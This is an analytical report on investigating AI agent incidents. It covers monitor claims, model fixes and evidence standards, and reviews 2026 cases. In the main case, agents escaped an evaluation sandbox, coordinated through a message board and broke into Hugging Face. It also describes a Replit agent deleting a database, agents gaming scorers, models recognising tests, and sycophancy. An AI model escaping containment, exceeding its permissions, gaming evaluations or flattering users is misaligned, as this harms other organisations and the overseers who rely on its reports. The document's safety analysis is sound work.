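After an incident, an organisation may say that a control it has since improved, or one it was using elsewhere, would have caught the event. OpenAI, for example, says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Such a claim may well be true and can help an organisation decide which control to extend, but it is easy to make because the organisation already knows what to look for. A rule that blocks one account number would have caught the wholesaler's £40,000 payment and might never catch anything else.

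A claim that a control would have caught an incident should name the version of the control. "The monitor we had in September would have caught this if we had connected it to the payment agent" means the design was adequate but the coverage wasn't. "The monitor we rewrote in October would have caught this" is a claim about a repair to the control. If the monitor is a language model, the version includes its instructions as well as the model.

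A claim that a monitor would have caught an incident should also use the threshold that would apply in practice. Suppose the wholesaler's monitor gives every run a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and alerts the clerk at 80. The £40,000 order scored 62, so the monitor would have caught it with a threshold of 60. But if 20 harmless runs a month score above 80 and 900 score above 60, the clerk might not have read the alert. The false-alarm rate therefore has to appear next to the claim.

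That rate needs a clear definition, because it can mean the share of alerts that are false or the share of harmless runs that are flagged. The 11.0 per cent in the Microsoft study is the share of monitors' reports that were false. A monitor that flags 1 per cent of the wholesaler's harmless runs may sound more accurate, but about 99 per cent of its alerts are false. The number of false alerts a month is usually easier to understand than either percentage.

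The workload must match too. Showing a monitor one transcript already known to be bad is an easier test than running it on a month of activity. The monitor should receive the same information it would have had at the time, in the same order and with the same delays. If it needs the complete transcript to recognise the attempt, it would have raised the alert only after the agent had finished. Even a timely alert shows only that the monitor would have detected the event, because stopping it also depends on the response.

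Finally, the evidence should include cases that nobody used to adjust the control. If engineers rewrite the monitor until it flags the £40,000 order, its success on that order is guaranteed. They should test it on other attempts, either set aside before the rewrite or planted by somebody unfamiliar with the new version. Even if nobody had adjusted the monitor, catching the original event would be only one success, which gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the miss rate.

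A well-supported entry in the wholesaler's report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Monitor as rewritten on 6 October, with no changes since |
| Threshold | 80, the setting now in use |
| Workload | All 100,000 runs in September, replayed in their original order |
| Result on the event | Alert 14 minutes after the order, 106 minutes before the bank released the money |
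| Expected response | Cancellation within 20 minutes on weekdays, none at weekends |
| False alarms | 35 in the month |
| Result on new cases | 59 of 60 planted orders flagged, so the miss rate could be as high as 8 per cent |

If the wholesaler has rerun the rewritten monitor only on the transcript of the incident, it can still report that the monitor flags this transcript, but it should add that the monitor's performance on other attempts is unknown.

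## Fixing the prompt or the model, and showing that the fix works

Even a monitor that flags 59 of 60 planted orders doesn't change how often the wholesaler's agent orders bad payments. Lowering that attempt rate requires a model fix, which can be anything from a new sentence in the system prompt to a newly trained model.

Restoring lost data does not fix the model that deleted it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database despite being told to change nothing during a code freeze. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back, but this did not make the agent less likely to delete a database again. Removing the agent's permission to delete databases would be a control repair rather than a model fix, because the agent could still try.

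Model fixes differ in how quickly they work and how far they reach. The times below are rough:

| Model fix | What it changes | Time to take effect | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The instructions for every run | Minutes to hours | Agents that use that prompt |
| Rollback or withdrawal | Which model runs, or whether it runs at all | Hours to a day or two | Every service the organisation can switch |
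| Fine-tuning | The parameters of an existing model | Days to weeks | Services that move to the new version |
| Repaired training task or reward | What a model learns in its next training run | Weeks to months | Services that use the resulting model |

### Changing the system prompt

The wholesaler can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, and every later run will use the new version. Other companies that use the same model with their own prompts get no benefit.

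Instructions can make a large difference. In Anthropic's replays of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, a firm note from the operator ended the attacks. But the Replit agent deleted the database despite a clear instruction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a prompt that works in a ten-minute test may fail several hours into a real task.

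A new prompt can also cause new problems, because the model applies it to every task. If the wholesaler tells the agent never to pay an account it is unsure about, the agent may stop paying new suppliers whom staff approved that morning.

### Rolling back or withdrawing the model

A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version. It is quick if the earlier version is still available, but a developer can't recall copies that outsiders have downloaded.

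Going back to an earlier model helps only if that model behaved better in the relevant way. Anthropic tested eight models on simulated coding tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 35 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent. A customer who went back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would probably have seen fewer attempts, but one who went back to Sonnet 4.6 might have seen more.

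Withdrawing a model stops its attempts only because the model is no longer running. When it returns, its attempt rate per run will be the same unless somebody changes it first. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor.

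### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used both of the faster remedies in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The model had not exceeded its authority, but the case is useful because the order of events is well documented.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

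OpenAI's explanation developed over the same week. After the prompt change, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the original system message had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the two prompts and showed that the old one had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI published a longer analysis on 2 May that focused on training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

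The prompt and the training may both have contributed. If OpenAI had closed an incident report on Monday morning with the old prompt listed as the cause and the new prompt as the fix, the report would have left out the training.

It is hard to tell how much the new prompt achieved, because OpenAI's account gives no rate of flattering answers before and after the change, and the rollback began within a day. The company may not have had a good baseline, because none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The results of the tests it did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

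The rollback removed the faulty version but did not change the process that had produced it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the rollback as complete and the changes to training and system prompts as still under way. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. An incident report should list these as separate actions, because new tests can take months longer than a rollback.

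### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reduce a tendency in every service that adopts the new version, whatever prompt the service uses. The training may take only hours, but choosing the examples and testing the result usually take longer.

A fine-tuned model can pass its tests and still misbehave in other circumstances. Earlier work found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such code, then tried to repair them by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The repaired models could look well behaved on the standard test questions. But even after all 10,000 examples, they could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data, for instance when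 they were told to give the answer as a Python string.

In a related experiment, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations during training. When 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. Adding the coding format to the questions raised the rate to 22.3 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1 per cent to 31.2 per cent.

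These experiments were small and artificial. The treatments were still useful because they also reduced misbehaviour when the coding cues were present. But a developer who sees a clean result on a general safety test may wrongly conclude that the behaviour has gone. The test should also include the circumstances in which the model learned or showed the behaviour.

Later training can also undo a fix. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning well-behaved models on agent tasks could make them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. A developer that fixes a model in March and fine-tunes it in June to work faster needs to repeat the March tests.

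### Repairing a training task or reward

Reinforcement learning can teach a model the wrong lesson if the scoring rewards cheating or a task has no honest solution. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both attributed their recent problems partly to their reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which models practise.

An engineer may be able to repair a faulty task in a day, but the repair won't help until the next training run and doesn't change a model that has already learned from the faulty task.

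Anthropic found faulty tasks of this kind in the training of Mythos 5. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a mock website or application and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in some computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because the environment was flawed. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of these tasks.

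Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, to see what flawed training can do. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs (error range about 26 to 52 per cent). None of the eight other models tested did so. This is good evidence that bad training can produce the tendency, but weaker evidence that repairing particular tasks will remove it, especially since Anthropic never found a definitive root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

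### An experiment on ten kinds of failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training fixes on their own. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the search could last up to 48 hours.

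The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests of the failure. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60 to 90 per cent has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method couldn't win by doing well on one test and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

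For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a test the researchers had hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always did better in Petri, a tool that audits a model by simulating difficult multi-turn conversations. When agents optimised for only one public test, the improvement did not generalise. An engineer who adjusts a model until it handles one incident correctly has the same problem.

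According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. In 26 of the 1,601 trials, an agent tried to get a higher score by luck by resubmitting an unchanged method.

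In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score is not an independent check.

All ten failures already had public tests, but a failure found in an incident may have none. Chen, Wen and Kirchner name unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach. They also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

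### Measuring the attempt rate before and after

After an incident, the organisation usually has to build its own test, and should begin by reproducing the attempt with the old version of the agent. If engineers can't get the old agent to order a bad payment, a clean result from the new agent isn't evidence that the fix works.

Engineers can replay a saved run with a new model or prompt while supplying the tool results recorded at the time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay and describes running it on a batch of 50 past cases without touching any live system. The method is harder to use when the new model takes an action that the old one didn't, because the saved run has no result for that action.

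Another language model can fill this gap by imitating the tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulator, built for OpenAI's internal coding agents. The simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. A second model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 per cent when the simulator had none of these aids.

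When Anthropic replayed its incidents with newer models, the models mostly behaved better, but they were continuing from another model's actions, usually for a single turn. Anthropic therefore ran a simulated version of the security exercise from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is too large to be chance. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

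As with a control, the test scenarios should be ones that nobody used to make the fix. For example, the wholesaler could collect 40 cases where its agent ordered bad payments, give 20 to the developer and withhold the other 20 for testing.

The old and new versions should run on the same scenarios, because comparing last month's live attempts with this month's is less reliable. Organisations tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better even if the fix does nothing. Usage also changes. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of that variation.

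### When the model recognises a test

A fall in the attempt rate can mean that the model behaves better or that it has become better at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether recorded sessions were tests or real use. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of sessions from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style questions were one sign of a test.

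Williams and colleagues divided their alignment tests into two groups, one on cheating and one from a September 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative). GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained a statement that it was being tested in between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of runs, depending on the group, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. If training lowers the rate of scheming on tests like these, researchers still have to find out whether the model schemes less in situations it does not identify as tests.

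Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly said the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore can't be sure how these models would behave in a real system.

Williams and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by using real conversations. They removed one of the old model's answers and had the new model write its own. The new model then showed signs of noticing a test about as rarely as in real use. When a behaviour's frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time.

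The predicted rates were less reliable. Across all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst prediction was 21 times too low: it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. An organisation should therefore treat a rate measured before release as a forecast and check it in live use. It should also record how often the agent mentions a test, and report the attempt rate separately for those runs.

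### Thirty thousand clean runs

Testing a fix for rare attempts takes very many runs. Before the fix, the wholesaler's agent ordered a bad payment in 1 run in 10,000. Suppose the developer runs the new version 30,000 times on ordinary tasks and sees no attempts. The upper bound on its attempt rate, calculated as for a control, is 3 divided by 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The test only just rules out the old rate and can't show that the fix cut attempts tenfold.

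To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, equal to three months of the wholesaler's normal use. A fix with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing that test.

Comparing the number of attempts each version makes over the same number of runs is fairer. If the old version makes 30 attempts in 300,000 runs and the new one makes 3 in another 300,000, the fix has almost certainly helped. The attempt rate could plausibly have fallen by a factor of 3 to 50.

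A cheaper method is to test the situations in which attempts are common:

live attempt rate = share of runs that reach the situation × attempt rate in that situation

Suppose 1 run in 4,000 involves a supplier whose bank details have just changed, and the old agent orders a bad payment in 40 per cent of those runs. Multiplying the two gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers then run each version 200 times, spread across the 20 locked-away situations, all of which involve changed details. The old version attempts a bad payment in 80 runs and the fixed version in 8, so the attempt rate in these situations has fallen from 40 to 4 per cent. This corresponds to a live rate of about 1 in 100,000.

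The new rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent, and the range would be wider if runs of the same situation tend to turn out alike. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no attempts in other situations and that the wholesaler knows how often this one occurs. Anthropic did not know how often the conditions in its simulated exercise arise in real use, so it could not convert its figures of 31 and 33 per cent into live rates.

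A test that is too small can miss a real difference. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without tasks on accepting legitimate obstacles and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Before release, the company compared it with a version whose training included those tasks. Mythos 5 did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the variation the company had seen between training runs. Employees found Mythos 5 much more usable, so Anthropic released it, a choice the company now considers a mistake.

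### New failures and live use

The tests have to include legitimate work, because an agent that refuses every payment also has an attempt rate of zero. They have to measure how many valid payments the new version completes, how many it wrongly refuses and how often it asks for help. In their larger experiments, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of tests.

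The new version should then go into limited use with every control still on. The wholesaler should count all attempts, including the ones its payment rule blocks, because actual losses are too rare to show whether the fix worked. Suppose the fix passes if the agent makes no more than three attempts in its first 100,000 live runs:

| True effect of the fix | Expected attempts | Chance of passing |
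|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% |
| Attempts halved | 5 | 27% |
| Attempts cut tenfold | 1 | 98% |

This check is good at catching a useless fix but passes a mediocre one about a quarter of the time. A longer period, with the limit adjusted to match, would separate the two better.

The results of testing a fix should include the number of runs as well as the dates. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access to its long-running model. Without the number of runs, readers can't work out how low the rate might be. OpenAI had also replayed a small set of past cases and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions. This is evidence about the controls, but it doesn't show how much the additional training reduced the model's attempts at such actions.

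### When to close the action

The organisation should set the limits for closing a model fix before it sees the results. The wholesaler's entry might look like this:

| Criterion | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The old version reproduces the attempt | At least 20 attempts in 200 runs | 80 |
| The new version does better on situations the developer has not seen | No more than 12 attempts in 200 runs | 8 |
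| Legitimate work continues | Valid payments completed fall by no more than 1 percentage point | Down from 98.1% to 97.9% |
| Live use confirms the result | No more than 3 attempts in 100,000 runs, with all controls on | 2 |
| The fix reaches every affected agent | All three payment agents | Two; the third still uses the old version |

The action stays open because of the third agent, but the wholesaler can record the fix as complete for the other two. It should also state what would reopen the action, such as a new model, a changed system prompt, a new tool or a fourth attempt within 100,000 runs.

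The report can list a quick prompt change as an interim measure before these tests are finished. To claim that the change lowered the attempt rate, the wholesaler needs the same evidence as for any other model fix.

### When no fix is known

Sometimes nobody knows how to fix the model, or the only known fix makes it perform its task too poorly. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, but the company still found their rates of harmful action concerning.

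The report should then say that no model fix is known. The wholesaler might write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Unknown. Replays ruled out the supplier list and the payment form |
| Attempt rate | About 1 in 10,000 runs, with no evidence of a fall |
| Interim measure | New instruction in the system prompt, effect not yet measured |
| Remaining risk | About one bad payment every two months, because the payment rule misses an estimated 5 per cent of attempts |
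| Decision | The finance director accepts this risk for three months, with a limit of £5,000 per payment |
| Next review | In three months, or when the developer releases a new model |

The payment limit is a control repair, and the wholesaler should test it as one. If the remaining risk is too high for anybody to accept, the wholesaler should take the agent off payments until it has a fix or a better control.

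If the wholesaler rents the model, it should send the developer the logs and a way to reproduce the attempt. It should keep the 20 locked-away situations to itself so that it can test the next model on them, even if the developer says the problem is fixed.

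## What the published reports of 2026 separate and what they mix

The wholesaler's incidents are invented, so its entries are tidy. During 2026, AI companies and outside reviewers published accounts of real incidents in which agents got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The fullest is OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, published on 26 August. OpenAI published a shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day.

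### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to find out what the models could do without them. Agents that should have worked alone began to exchange messages through an internal software service. Some then reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part.

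OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on other services. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its own customers' data or its products. In a separate sequence that ended on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials.

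Two of the events OpenAI describes were near misses. Agents replaced a trusted file in an internal store with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it. The agents also proposed a change to private Hugging Face code, but nobody merged it. OpenAI gives neither event a severity rating, and it describes the whole attack only in words such as "unprecedented". To rate the potential severity of the two events, it would have had to work out who might have run the altered file or code.

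### The warnings and the response

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices instances of this and an agent using a message board |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the internal software service |
| 27 June | A monitor raises an alert. On-call staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop |
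| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. Another alert follows, and responders find the break-in |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI repairs and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Security evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitor alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
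| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The monitor worked on 27 June, but the response to its alert failed. The responders traced the alert to the right evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but they let the run continue. Stopping it might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents in July were in new runs and used a different weakness. It might, however, have led to a closer look before the evaluations resumed.

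OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much to blame the response. The companion piece says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says they "could have". The difference would matter to an auditor, because "should have" is an admission that a control did not operate properly, and "could have" may mean only that somebody missed a chance to respond sooner.

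A detection entry for the attack should also name Hugging Face as the detector, and add that OpenAI noticed related activity six days after the attack ended. In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask about its own data. The two companies connected their investigations three days later, when OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The August report sets out this sequence clearly.

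Containment also has several dates, and a form with a single box for the end date would lose most of them. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July and had blocked new runs by 20 July. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

### The repair that agents got around

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, rebuilt it, removed a shared credential from new jobs and blocked the weak points it had found. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet after finding another weakness that nobody had known about. Later that day they set up a new message board.

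The control repair probably worked as OpenAI designed it to, since the agents had to find a new route. But the three failed attempts were weak evidence that the service was now secure. By the calculation used for the payment rule, three blocked attempts in a row can't exclude a miss rate as high as 63 per cent, even assuming the next attempt is of the same kind. The failed attempts were better evidence that agents were still trying. OpenAI doesn't say whether anybody noticed these attempts at the time.

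Nobody had changed the research model, which had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Clearing the board did not change what it had learned. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that out-of-bounds probing of computer systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. In some tasks, the model earned a reward for achieving its goal this way.

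This is reasonable evidence that training strengthened the tendency, although it comes from OpenAI's own monitors and covers part of one run. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

A report written on 6 July with a finding on each rate would have recorded that the known routes were closed, the model was unchanged and attempts were continuing. Anyone deciding whether to resume on 7 July could then have seen that safety depended on the rebuilt service having no other weakness, when the agents had just found a previously unknown one.

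This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, though another team had seen signs of it in May. A model fix would also have taken much longer than two days, but OpenAI could have kept the evaluations off or resumed them with someone watching.

The timeline in the companion piece lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, the same day the agents regained access, but according to the technical report the service was online on 6 July. A reader who saw only the companion piece would miss the day and a half in which the repair seemed to have worked.

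### Why the agents kept trying

Much of the pressure came from the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

According to Greenblatt, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is more than the 22 per cent that OpenAI's models never solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have solved some impossible tasks by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the answer was right, so such cheating would have counted as success.

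The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said they were looking for the test solutions. Greenblatt's investigation found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already worked out the correct answer but believed the scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have found it properly. OpenAI's companion piece contains both explanations. It calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but also says that most agents already had the answer and that the attack didn't raise their scores.

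The remedy depends on the explanation. Hiding the solutions better would help against an agent looking for them, but not against one trying to fool a scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would help in both cases, though only in this test. OpenAI plans instead to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which could help in other settings if it works.

### The four-part plan

OpenAI discusses the lessons for security and for alignment (making models behave as intended) in separate chapters, which helps a reader keep the two findings apart. Its plan has four parts:

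| Part | Examples | Type of action | Evidence or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Tighter network limits, stronger sandboxes, automated tests of controls | Control repair | No test results |
| Monitoring | Wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, staff on call at all hours | Control repair | Goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes; claim of an earlier alert |
| Alignment | New training data, rewards and evaluations | Mostly model fix | No measured effect |
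| Incident response | Severity triggers, clear authority to stop a run | Control repair | Rules still in development |

OpenAI labels its measures for security, monitoring and incident response "Changes made", although many are still under way. The alignment part, which has no such label, lists 13 measures: three for pretraining (the first stage of a model's training), seven for reinforcement learning and three for evaluation. None of the 13 has a measured effect, a named owner or a completion date.

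The other parts also lack named owners and deadlines, but a reader could check some of their promises. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. An auditor could count how many of those runs had a monitor. But an auditor can't check "training models to be more honest" until OpenAI says which test it will use and what result it wants.

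OpenAI doesn't claim to have a proven model fix, and it would be unfair to expect one five weeks after the discovery. When it published the report, it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence about how its models behave. That works like a closure criterion, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI also withdrew the research model and encrypted the remaining copies. This stopped that model's attempts but did not show how to prevent similar attempts by other models. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access. GPT-5.6 Sol had also joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the tendency was not limited to one unusual prototype.

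The planned severity triggers address the failure of 27 June most directly. OpenAI says they will cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security. Because an attempt is enough, a blocked action could trigger a response before any harm occurs. OpenAI also plans severity thresholds for training, which will determine whether staff contain a problem immediately, deal with it during the run or wait until the next one. OpenAI hasn't published the levels, so outsiders can't yet tell how it would have rated the June alert.

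### What the safeguards would have done

In the chapter on alignment, under a heading about detection, OpenAI makes several claims about how its existing safeguards would have performed. These claims mix controls (the filters and the reviewing model) with a model fix (the system prompt).

OpenAI says the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is easy to believe, because ExploitGym asks for attacks on software. But the filters would also have flagged agents that were doing what the test required, stopping the evaluation along with the attack, so OpenAI had switched them off. Greenblatt and the other investigators also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not assess this.

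OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of records or the false-alarm rate, and "most" is hard to interpret without knowing how the actions depend on one another. Suppose the reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others. If any one of 20 actions would do the damage, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one gets through. An attack that needs five in a row to get through would succeed only 1 time in 100,000. The reviewer also blocks some actions and refers others to the user, who may not be available during an overnight evaluation.

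OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production setup, meaning the system prompt and the software around the model. OpenAI identifies this setup as ChatGPT's in one passage of the technical report and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another, where it calls the result preliminary.

A reduction that large would be a major finding about the attempt rate, but OpenAI doesn't state the starting rate or the number of runs. If the models compromised infrastructure in 30 per cent of runs before, a hundredfold drop means 0.3 per cent, and about 1,000 runs without a compromise would be enough to support it. If the starting rate was 3 per cent, OpenAI would need about 10,000.

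OpenAI also does not say which model it tested. OpenAI had shut down the research model by 25 July and, according to Greenblatt, told the outside investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The hundredfold drop may therefore come from a model that played little or no part in the attack. It is unclear whether the test counts attempts or only successful break-ins. If it counts only break-ins, permission checks in the surrounding software could account for some of the drop, and the figure would mix the attempt rate with the miss rate.

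Even a reliable figure for production would not apply to tests that deliberately omit production safeguards. OpenAI says it will bring models back into research use job by job, with conditions on prompts, networks and monitoring. The attempt rate under those conditions would be the useful measurement.

Finally, OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The standard for retrospective claims requires the monitor's version, threshold and false-alarm rate, and OpenAI gives none of them. The company also says it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour for its review of past runs. It doesn't say whether the deployed monitor includes those improvements. If it does, its success on this incident is much less impressive.

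A day's notice would have been valuable, because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on a single Hugging Face server to having high-level access to several of the company's clusters. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and its new pause rule gives them another 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert. Together these steps would take up to an hour, which is fast enough if both work. But staff had an alert two weeks before the attack, so the claim depends more on the new rule for responders than on the new monitor.

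### Six days inside OpenAI

By 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), AI executives were demanding more details about the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 29 July it agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI. They reported gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. Their records of individual agents, which included the agents' reasoning, grew from about 285 to about 1,300. To check how complete these were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board.

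About 1,200 agents used that board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5 per cent took part. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI's companion piece adds that a few declined for ethical reasons. Both percentages are attempt rates, and the difference between them shows how much the agents' situation mattered. A test of agents working alone could miss the problem almost entirely.

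The message board also makes the simple formula for expected harm unreliable, because the formula assumes that runs are independent. If a control misses 1 attempt in 1,000 and 1,200 agents each try once, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70 per cent. If that agent tells the others how it got through, the control may stop hardly any of their later attempts.

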